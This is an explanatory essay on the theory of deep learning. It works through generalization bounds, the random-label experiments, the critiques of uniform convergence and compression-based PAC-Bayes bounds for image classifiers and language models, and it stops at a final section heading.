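# What a satisfactory scientific theory of deep learning would have to deliver

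## What there is to explain, and four standards for explaining it

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, from photo search to chatbots. It uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the general form of the function, but they don't write rules for tasks such as telling a cat from a dog. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the function gives mostly correct answers on a large set of examples. Theorists of deep learning try to explain why this works as well as it does and to predict what it will produce.

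Researchers do not agree on what a finished theory would look like. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) collects some of their opinions. One researcher, Andrew Gordon Wilson, asked what people mean when they say "we need a theory of deep learning", and doubted that many would give the same answer.

### How a network learns

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a fixed operation such as replacing negative values with zero. The whole network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full list of weights.

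The smallest useful example has one neuron, which passes on its sum unchanged. Suppose it has to work out the bill in a café from the number of coffees, x₁, and the number of cakes, x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The training data consist of a single receipt: one coffee and one cake, 6 dollars. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss, and a common choice is the squared error, here (w₁ + w₂ − 6)². If both weights start at zero, the loss is 36. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, computes how steeply the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight a little way downhill:

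new θ = old θ − η × gradient

The step size η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that someone chooses before training. The gradient is initially −12 for each weight, so with η = 0.1 both weights move to 1.2 and the loss drops to about 13. The next step takes them to 1.92 and the loss to about 4.7. Every step removes 40 percent of the remaining shortfall, and both weights approach 3.

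The training error, which is the error on the data used for training, is now zero. The test error is the error on data that played no part in training. Suppose the café really charges 2 dollars for a coffee and 4 for a cake. A new customer who has three coffees and one cake pays 10 dollars, but the network predicts 12, so the squared error is 4. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error, and a network generalizes well when its test error is also low.

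If the café charged 3 dollars for everything, the same weights would get every bill right. The network and its training would be identical in the two cases, and only the café would differ. The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward make the corresponding point about image recognition in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025). In photographs, brightness mostly changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and they argue that any account of why networks generalize must include this structure.

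The café network is also overparameterized, meaning it has enough adjustable numbers to fit its training data exactly, whatever the labels. Infinitely many pairs of weights would match any total on the receipt. Weights of 6 and 0 fit the actual total, as do −100 and 106. Gradient descent arrives at 3 and 3 because it starts both weights at zero and changes them equally at each step. A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well is called an inductive bias, and whether it helps again depends on the café.

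### The puzzle

Real networks follow the same recipe on a larger scale. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights, on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, which is about 21 weights per photograph. Large networks often generalize well, and frequently better than small ones, even though one would expect a network with so many weights per example to fit the accidents of its training set and do badly on anything new. The classical limit on the generalization gap, roughly √(p/m) for p weights and m examples according to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), is more than 4 here, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

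The training code for a large network may run to fewer than a hundred lines, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, and a researcher can look up every weight, gradient and training example. Still, nobody can derive from all this what a large model will learn or how well it will do. A few lines of algebra give the answer for the café network, but the usual way to find out for a large network is to train it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, attribute the difficulty to complexity. The equations of training are known, but they couple billions of quantities, and nobody has found a simple description of the data that drive them.

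The questions theorists ask have shifted over the decades. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists in the mid-twentieth century first asked what simple networks can represent. Once researchers began treating learning as a statistical problem, they asked when learning from a limited sample generalizes, and they obtained clean proofs for simple models. Networks with many layers then performed better than could be proved this way. They also had regularities that nobody had derived beforehand, and researchers turned to what happens during training in practice, a question that calls for experiment as much as mathematics.

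Not everyone thinks the puzzle is so deep. In the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, Wilson says that treating it as one fails to acknowledge progress, and notes that statisticians were using models with more parameters than data points well before the current wave of deep learning. Much of the disagreement is about what people want explained, and they use four different standards.

### Four standards

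A *guarantee* is a proved upper limit on a network's error. It answers the question of how badly the network could do on new data, and its model is mathematics. The simplest theorem of this type already shows the main idea. Suppose someone fixes a list of N candidate functions before seeing any data, and training picks one of them with the help of n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

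error on new data ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

provided the new data come from the same source as the old. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, read ln N as a measure of how many bits it takes to single out one function from the list. Take 50,000 training images and 95 percent confidence. If 1,000 bits are enough, the square root comes to 0.08, so the error on new images is at most 8 percentage points above the training error. If it takes a million bits, the square root is 2.6 and the theorem, though still true, is useless. Success therefore means a limit that is non-vacuous, that is, better than what guessing would achieve. For some purposes this may be all one needs. Max Welling, another contributor to the survey, is content to leave parts of these systems unexplained if someone can certify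 them for their intended use, and remarks that he boards airplanes without knowing how their software works.

A team about to pay for a large training run wants to know the likely result, not the worst possible one. *Advance prediction* is the standard that a theory should predict measurable results of a run, such as the final test error or the best learning rate, before anyone makes the run. A theory meets this standard when the prediction is recorded and a later measurement agrees with it. Physics is the model, and a demanding one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the gravity we measure on the ground also holds the Moon in its orbit, whereas deep learning has few theories that apply far beyond the conditions in which researchers developed them. Retrodiction, which means deriving an already known result from a theory, counts for less than advance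 prediction because a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the assumptions to produce it.

A *mechanistic account* of a trained network identifies the algorithm it carries out and the parts that do so. The café network multiplies each count by a price and adds the results, with w₁ as the price of a coffee and w₂ as the price of a cake. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed working towards a similar account of an image classifier. Taking cell biology and neuroscience as its models, it proposed studying single neurons and the connections between them as early microscopists studied cells. One demanding test of such an account is whether people can use it to rebuild the mechanism. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out from the weights how a network detects curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. Its neurons responded much like the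 originals.

This may have limits. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to never lose, with the board game Go, for which nobody has found a short list of rules for playing well. They argue that recognizing everyday objects is more like Go, because most of what a network must learn is a large number of particular facts about the world, such as what balloons are made of and who tends to hold them. A complete account of such a network might exist and still be too long for anyone to understand.

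An *effective theory* leaves out most of that detail and accurately describes a few large-scale quantities within a stated range. It follows the example of thermodynamics, which describes the gas in a boiler by its temperature, pressure and volume without tracking its molecules. Those quantities are enough for most purposes, and statistical mechanics later showed why. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, think networks can be treated the same way. We already know the microscopic rules, since engineers wrote them, but we lack an account of the regularities that appear when millions of neurons act together, and of why training yields one function and not another. Simon and colleagues have similar hopes for what they call learning mechanics. An effective theory can be useful without being exact. Preetum Nakkiran, also in the survey, cites Boyle's law, which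 relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The law was slightly wrong and was justified only much later, but it captured something real.

Lillicrap and Kording, writing about the brain, point out a weakness in the analogy with gases. Atoms in a gas are interchangeable and keep no long record of their past, whereas brain cells may each be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network look more like brain cells in this respect. An effective theory may therefore describe averages well, such as the loss over many thousands of images, but explain little of what a network has learned about balloons.

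### One image classifier, judged four ways

Even for a single system, an explanation can meet one standard without meeting another. One example is a classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The example has to be a composite, because the relevant researchers worked on different networks.

A guarantee on the classifier's error is easy to get. Suppose we keep 10,000 photographs out of training, and the finished classifier gets 24 percent of them wrong. Since the classifier was complete before anyone looked at these photographs, there is only one candidate, so ln N is zero. The formula then puts the error on new photographs below about 25.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee is sound, but it doesn't describe what the classifier learned, and it would hold equally for a person who sorted the photographs by hand.

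Tighter limits in the research literature can share this defect. Lotfi and colleagues proved an upper limit of 93.5 percent on ImageNet error, where guessing gives 99.9 percent, and lowered it to 40.9 percent by using part of the training data to choose the starting point of the proof. But most of the learning then happens in the part of training that the theorem does not cover. They write that a limit that does no better than a check on held-out data offers "no explanation for generalization at all". They consider the looser limit more informative because it covers all of training and depends on how far one can compress the trained network.

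Rosenfeld and colleagues supply the forecast. They trained small versions of their networks on portions of the data and fitted a formula to the errors. Its core is

error ≈ a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

for n training examples and m weights, with a further adjustment, which they chose for convenience, for networks so small that they do no better than guessing. From networks with up to a sixteenth of the weights and an eighth of the photographs they extrapolated to the larger ones. The mean and the standard deviation of the relative error both stayed under 5 percent. As advance prediction this is a clear success. Yet they do not claim that the formula is the true relationship, and they leave its theoretical explanation to others. Another curve of nearly the same shape would have forecast just as well.

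For the mechanistic account, Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. In an early layer they found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. As they rotated a picture, one neuron's response weakened and the response of the neuron for the next angle grew. The strongest weights feeding such a neuron lie along the shape of the curve it detects. Later layers combine wheels and windows to detect cars. These findings can't be used to calculate the network's error rate, or to predict how it would change if the network were trained on twice as many photographs. The account is also far from complete. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no evident feature in common, and Olah and colleagues say they have "only scratched the surface" of a single model.

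An effective theory of the same classifier might describe how its average error falls during training, or how the best learning rate changes as the layers get wider, without mentioning curves or cats. Batterman and Woodward give a general reason to expect such splits. The question of why networks of this type generalize is about features they share, and those features may not correspond to categories that people recognize. Why one particular network labels a given picture "dog" is a separate question, and answering one question may not answer the other.

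### Theorem, regularity, explanation

Results in this field differ in kind as well as in the standard they serve. A theorem about a simplified model is certain, but only for that model. For example, the café network provably ends with equal weights, because both weights have the same gradient at every step and so never separate, and for any learning rate below 0.5 the shortfall shrinks to zero. This proof depends on there being a single receipt. With the second one, for three coffees and a cake, gradient descent with a small enough step finds the true prices of 2 and 4. Much of the theory of deep learning consists of theorems like this about networks far simpler than those in use, and researchers need experiments to find out whether the conclusions carry over.

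By contrast, a fitted regularity like the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues describes real networks. But it comes with no explanation of why it holds, so it gives no indication of where it will stop holding.

An explanation has to do more than either. It has to derive what real networks do from facts about their form, training and data, so that we can also work out what would happen if one of those facts were different. A model can predict accurately without explaining in this way. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts that Ptolemy's Earth-centered model, with its many adjustable parts, predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's first Sun-centered model. But Copernicus's model was simpler, and Kepler could refine it into one that Newton could then derive from gravity. The essay expresses a strong suspicion that deep learning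 will never have a full theory of that sort.

Explanations are also easier to propose than to confirm. Nguyen notes that several plausible ones often fit the same behavior, and that researchers propose many of them after the fact. Researchers can test an explanation by changing a condition it depends on and checking whether the behavior changes as expected. For example, convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighborhoods, usually outperform networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. If the reason is that nearby pixels are related, the advantage should vanish when the pixels are shuffled. Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and the advantage vanished.

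## Networks that fit random labels, and the failure of classical bounds

In 2016 another group of researchers changed only the labels, just as the earlier experiment had shuffled only the pixels. They trained ordinary image classifiers on pictures with randomly chosen labels, and the classifiers still learned those labels. This was a problem for the established mathematical theory of generalization, whose guarantees assume that a learner has a limited range of functions to choose from.

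### Bounds that hold for every function at once

The theorem for a list of N candidate functions contains the term ln N because training picks a function after looking at the data. If a thousand people each guess ten coin flips, the chance that someone gets all ten right is better than even, but this is no evidence that the same person will do well on the next ten. The function with the lowest training error may likewise fit the training data by chance.

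The classical remedy is to prove that training error is close to the error on new data for every available function simultaneously, so that it doesn't matter which one training picks. This property is uniform convergence. A network can compute far too many functions to list, so theorists replace ln N with a measure of how flexible the whole class of functions is. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies

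|error on new data − training error| ≤ C × √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of training examples, C is a fixed constant and d measures flexibility. The vertical bars make the bound two-sided: it limits the difference in either direction.

The best-known choice for d is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who judges mangoes by color and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a straight line separates the good from the bad. Three mangoes that do not lie in a row can be good or bad in eight combinations, and some line produces each of them. No set of four mangoes allows this. If they sit at the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from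 the other pair. So the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. For two labels, a class has uniform convergence, whatever the source of the data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For networks of the usual type, the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, according to *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017).

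Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the inputs one actually has. Toss a coin for each input xᵢ to get a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average over many rounds of tosses:

R = average over σ of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) for any h in the class ]

A single fixed function scores about 0, since it agrees with random labels half the time. A class that can match any labels scores 1. R replaces the term in d in the bound, so the bound is useless when R is 1.

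### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, came close to carrying out this definition as an experiment. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and gave every image a random class. Their networks were small versions of two convolutional designs, Inception and AlexNet, and plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They changed no hyperparameters when they switched from true to random labels. The table shows their results with all regularizers turned off. (A regularizer is a device meant to keep a network from fitting accidents of its training data.)

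| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

After training on random labels, every network scored about 10 percent on the test images, the same as guessing. After training on the true labels, the Inception network scored far higher than the plain network with three hidden layers, although both fitted their training data perfectly and the plain network had more weights.

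On ImageNet, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels. Random labels did not make training much harder either. The retrospective essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* reports that they slowed training on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, then shuffled each image differently, then replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted the training data in each case. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can learn the patterns in its data while memorizing the rest.

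Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. The first layer turns each input into a single number, which puts the inputs in order, and gives each input a neuron that responds only to that input and later ones. One can then set the output weights in the same order, because each new weight doesn't change the network's outputs for earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment, the formula gives 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table.

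Regularizers restrict a network and help it generalize, but they do not account for most of the generalization. Three common ones are weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. Turning off all three on ImageNet lowered test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 percent, still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, the network still fitted 91.18 percent of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, the one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels.

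### Why a bound must depend on the data

If a bound on the generalization gap depends only on the network's design, the training procedure and the number of examples, it has the same value for random labels as for true ones. With random labels, the Inception network in the table has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 0.9. It is therefore at least 0.9 for the network trained on true labels too, although that network's actual gap is 14 points.

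Gradient descent itself found the functions that fit random labels, so the bounds still fail if we count only the functions it can reach. The same argument applies to uniform stability, which is a property of the training procedure rather than the class of functions. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, in the worst case over all data sets, so it is the same for true and random labels.

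These results refute the explanation that networks generalize because they have few functions to choose from, but not the classical theorems on which it was built. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a simple class of functions is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. A flexible class may still do well on the sources that suit it, but the theorems don't identify those sources.

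### Measuring the trained weights

After Zhang and colleagues presented their work in 2017, many theorists turned to bounds that depend on a network's trained weights. These weights reflect the data, so the bound can differ between true and random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues argued that a suitable measure of complexity should be lower for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random labels, and should fall as layers get wider if test error falls too. Adding data with true labels should raise it only slightly, whereas each random label requires new memorization.

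Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined two quantities. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Multiplied over all layers, the norms limit how sharply the output can change when the input changes a little. The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. Leaving out logarithms and a small term for confidence, their bound is

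error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + S·B / (γ√n)

where B is the typical size of an input, and S is the product of the spectral norms times a correction for the distance of the weights from a fixed reference point. If the reference point is the network's initial weights, S depends on how far training has moved them. Anyone may choose γ. Dividing S by γ matters because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing a single decision.

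For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar with true and random labels, but after Bartlett and colleagues divided them by S, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Neyshabur and colleagues likewise found that several margin-adjusted norms were higher after training on random labels, and that the difference grew as they added data. Many other measures followed, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes a comparison that tested more than 40 of them.

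So these bounds pass the test that the classical ones failed, but they are far too large to guarantee anything about a realistic network. Small weights are also not a reliable sign of good generalization. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a simpler method that picks the smallest-norm solution that fits the data exactly. When they preprocessed the images with a filter, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved, from 1.2 to 0.6 percent.

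### Bounds that grow as data are added

A bound that is too large can still be informative if it follows the trend of the real error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked the trend that matters most, how the error changes with the amount of training data. They trained fully connected networks, five layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, on MNIST sets of different sizes, updating the weights after each image. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one once 99 percent of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

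With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m. Together these outweighed the √m in the bounds' denominators, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one both grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third but makes the bounds more than six times larger, which on its own would suggest that the network was memorizing more and more.

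The size of the effect depends on how the network is trained. When Nagarajan and Kolter updated the weights after every 32 images, the bounds did fall, as m^(−0.23), but the test error fell faster, as m^(−0.44). Choosing a larger γ didn't fix the problem in the original setting, and the norms also grew with a different loss.

### A classifier that stores noise harmlessly

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no measure of the weights can repair the failure of classical bounds, as long as the proof uses two-sided uniform convergence.

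Each input has a signal part with few coordinates and a noise part with very many, and its label y is +1 or −1. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. The noise consists of D random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and predicts the sign of the sum. Its weights start at zero, and one gradient step adds y times the input for every training example. The signal weights become 2mu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

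Multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, so that a positive result means a correct prediction. The signal then always contributes 2mu · 2u = 4m × (1/m) = 4. The noise contributes different amounts in three cases:

- On a new example, the stored noise has nothing to do with the new noise. Their product averages 0, with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). If D is 1,024 times m, this is 1, and the total is negative only about once in 30,000 cases.
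- On a training example, the stored sum includes that example's own noise, which contributes about 32. The total is about 36, so the prediction is correct.
- On a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the same term contributes about −32. The total is about −28, so the prediction is wrong.

Reversing the sign of the noise throughout the training set S gives a new set, S′. The classifier trained on S gets nearly all of S′ wrong, even though it is almost perfect on new data. S′ is exactly as probable a training set as S, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative.

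Uniform convergence requires training error and error on new data to be close for every function in the class, on all data sets except a small fraction δ. Even in the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that this procedure actually produces, all with negligible error on new data, the classifier trained on S has an error of 1 on the mirror-image data set S′. Every data set has an equally likely mirror image, so excluding all such mismatches would mean exempting half of all data sets, and the theorem allows at most a quarter. The best possible two-sided bound is therefore close to 1.

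The example also shows why norms grow. Each training example adds its noise to the weights, so their norm after m examples is about 6√m. A standard bound for linear classifiers divides this norm by √m, so the bound does not shrink as data is added.

To see whether real training does anything similar, Nagarajan and Kolter took two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell which sphere a point lay on. As the training set size m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and flipped its label. Points are spread evenly over both spheres, so the new set is again as likely as the old one, but the network misclassified all of it. Plots showed the decision boundary bulging around each training point far enough to enclose the neighboring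 point on the other sphere. Near new points, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres, as it should.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions near the training data. The experiment with spheres makes this plausible, but the task is artificial, and the mirrored dataset it relies on is harder to construct for photographs.

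### How learning theorists replied

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their construction does not rule out every approach. The classifier does worse on S′ than on new data, which is the opposite of overfitting, so the argument does not apply to a one-sided bound that limits only how far the error on new data can exceed the training error. Such bounds are hard to prove because the usual tools work in both directions. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists normally state as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in these examples. One can also prove a good bound for an altered network. Setting the linear classifier's noise weights to zero leaves few weights and gives an excellent bound, but that bound does not carry over to the original classifier. The argument also does not cover networks trained with explicit weight decay.

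In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) compare the learned function with a surrogate, such as the function the same procedure would have learned from the same inputs without the label errors. The generalization gap then splits into the surrogate's gap, which uniform convergence bounds, and the differences between the two functions, which require other arguments. This works in linear regression and in an example modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, but uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

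Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, kept more of the classical method. They require closeness only for functions that fit the data set at hand exactly. A classifier that gets everything in S′ wrong does not count when S′ is the data set, so the troublesome pair disappears. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, they proved that every exact fit whose weights have length at most B has

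error on new data ≤ (1 + a small term) × B² × (average squared length of an input) / n

Under certain conditions on the data, this limit falls to the level of the noise in the labels, which no method can beat. This explains how a model can fit noisy data exactly and still generalize. Bartlett and Long (2020) showed in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that no tight bound can depend only on the learned function and the sample size. Their result does not rule out the bound from Koehler and colleagues, which also uses the fact that the training error is zero. But the proof of that bound assumes normally distributed data and a linear model, so it does not apply to deep networks.

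Even after these replies, any theory of generalization must still meet two demands. It must give different results for true and random labels, and the error it leads us to expect must fall as data are added. A bound based on the number of weights shrinks with more data but is the same for any labels. The spectral bounds differ between true and random labels, but they grew with the data in the MNIST runs with single-image updates. Both kinds of bound are valid theorems, but their values are vacuous for networks of realistic size, so neither works as a guarantee there. Nor does either predict a network's error or describe what it has learned. The two demands are also weak, since testing a network on held-out photographs satisfies both without explaining anything.

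## Bounds that are not vacuous, from digit recognition to language models

The bounds that fail on random labels add the same allowance for flexibility to every function's training error. Other bounds give each function its own allowance, which is small if the function has a short description. In 2017 this approach produced the first error bounds better than guessing for networks with far more weights than training examples. Researchers have since extended it to ImageNet and to language models with billions of weights.

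### An allowance for each function

If a function h is fixed before seeing any data, its training error on n independent examples is an average, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard probability result about such averages, implies that the chance that the error of h on new data exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

As with the classical bounds, the limit has to hold for all available functions at once. Suppose they form a list, possibly an endless one (mathematicians call such a set countable). Before seeing the data, we assign each function h a prior probability P(h), such that all these numbers add up to at most 1. We accept a total risk δ that the theorem fails, and allot the share δ × P(h) of that risk to h. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × P(h) and solving for ε gives the allowance for h. The chance that even one function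 on the list exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h on the list satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

If N functions each have prior probability 1/N, this bound reduces to the earlier theorem about N candidates. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that any prior gives a valid bound as long as we choose it before seeing the data. Training need not use the prior, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

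We can build a useful prior from file sizes. Give every function its own code in bits, chosen so that no code is the beginning of another. If the code for h has L bits, we can set P(h) = 2^(−L). These probabilities add up to at most 1, because 2^(−L) is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses begins with that code, and no series can begin with two of the codes. Since ln 1/P(h) = L × ln 2, or about 0.69 L, the allowance depends on how short a description of the function we can find. The length of the shortest program that produces h is its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute this in general, but we can use the size of any compressed file that stores the network instead, with a small correction for marking where the file ends.

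Take 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, so that ln 1/δ is about 3. A network that fits into 1 kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, has ln 1/P(h) ≈ 5,545, and its allowance is √(5,548/100,000) ≈ 0.24. If it gets 5 percent of the training examples wrong, its error on new data is at most 29 percent. For a network of 1 megabyte the allowance is about 7.4, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. With ten classes and no training errors, the limit is better than guessing only if the file is smaller than about 15 kilobytes. The small Inception network that fitted CIFAR-10 has 1.6 million weights, so its file would have to use less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

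The same arithmetic shows how these bounds pass the random-label test. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains a record of those labels, which no code can compress, so its description will almost certainly take about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10) or more. That is 21 kilobytes, and it makes the allowance at least 1.07. A network that has learned real regularities may have a far shorter description, even if the same architecture can memorize noise.

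### From single functions to distributions over weights

If weights can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact combination of weights typically has prior probability zero, and its allowance is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a whole region of weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a probability distribution Q over the weights, and to a randomized network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

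average error on new data ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over the same draws, measures how far Q departs from the prior P. If Q puts all its probability on one function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is nearly the same as the countable bound.

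A calculation for a single weight shows how much a wider region lowers the divergence. Let the prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q be normal with mean w and standard deviation s. The divergence is then ½(w² + s² − 1 − ln s²). If the network works only when the weight is close to 0.5, so that w = 0.5 and s = 0.01, the divergence is 4.2. If the network works about as well with s = 0.5, the divergence is 0.44. A network therefore gets a good bound when most of its weights can vary without hurting its performance much.

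Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, turned this into a procedure. The idea goes back to Langford and Caruana (2001), who tested how far they could move each weight of a network with two hidden neurons. In a network with millions of weights, changing one usually has almost no effect, so testing them one at a time gives little information. Dziugaite and Roy instead trained a network in the usual way, then ran gradient descent again to minimize a version of the bound itself, adjusting the mean and standard deviation of every weight together.

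Dziugaite and Roy's bounds on the error were between 16 and 22 percent on a two-class version of MNIST, where guessing gives 50 percent error. Classical bounds on this data set are already vacuous for a network with 72 neurons in its first layer. A check on held-out data put the error below about 3 percent, so the theorem explains only part of the network's success, as Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge. The bounds apply to the randomized network and don't guarantee anything about the one that ordinary training produced.

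### Compressing image classifiers and language models

Non-vacuous bounds for larger networks required shorter descriptions of those networks. According to *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026), Zhou and co-authors measured a network's complexity by its code length in 2019 and applied this approach to ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues then shortened the code by training only within a small random subspace, which means they picked a limited number of random directions in the space of all weights and let training move the network only along those. A random seed reproduces the directions, so the file has to store only how far the network moved along each, rounded to a few levels. This gave their ImageNet limit of 93.5 percent.

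Language models posed new problems. They predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and their loss is −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to the token that followed. This loss has no upper limit, and the theorem requires independent examples, whereas the tokens in a text depend on one another. In 2024 Lotfi and co-authors capped the loss by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, and they addressed the dependence by counting whole documents as examples. But language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues recount in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025) that a non-vacuous bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely hurt its performance. In a second paper, Lotfi and co-authors counted single tokens as examples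 instead. Their theorem bounds the average loss when the preceding text stays fixed and only the next token is drawn anew.

Finzi and colleagues improved on this for compute-optimal models, whose size and training data are balanced to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computing power. Such models have about 20 training tokens per weight. Their limit on the loss is

training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

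where V is the number of different tokens and C is the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens. Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, the term √(2C) is the price of mixing in guesses, and the last term is the harm done by rounding the weights. With 3 bits per weight, C is about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues give typical values for the four added terms that come to roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 in total.

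The training loss is around 2, and uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens gives about 11. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and the limit of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The limit is clearly not vacuous, but it allows a much larger gap between training and test loss than the tiny one measured for models that see their data only about once. The guarantee applies to the rounded and smoothed copy of the model. It covers only new continuations of training texts, so it does not directly limit the loss on new documents.

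Finzi and colleagues also asked why larger models should generalize better. With a fixed number of bits per weight, C stays the same at every size, and so do the two largest terms. Another way to estimate the description length is to count the bits needed to send the training text to someone who has an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each token with the current model, using as many bits as the model's loss on that token, and then both sides train on it. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits needed to send the text with the final model leaves the description length of the model alone, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level. In the Pythia models, an open family, this length grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. The description per training token therefore shrinks as models and data grow together.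 For the models they tested, however, counting the bits in the rounded weights still gave the tighter limit.

### Describing only what changed

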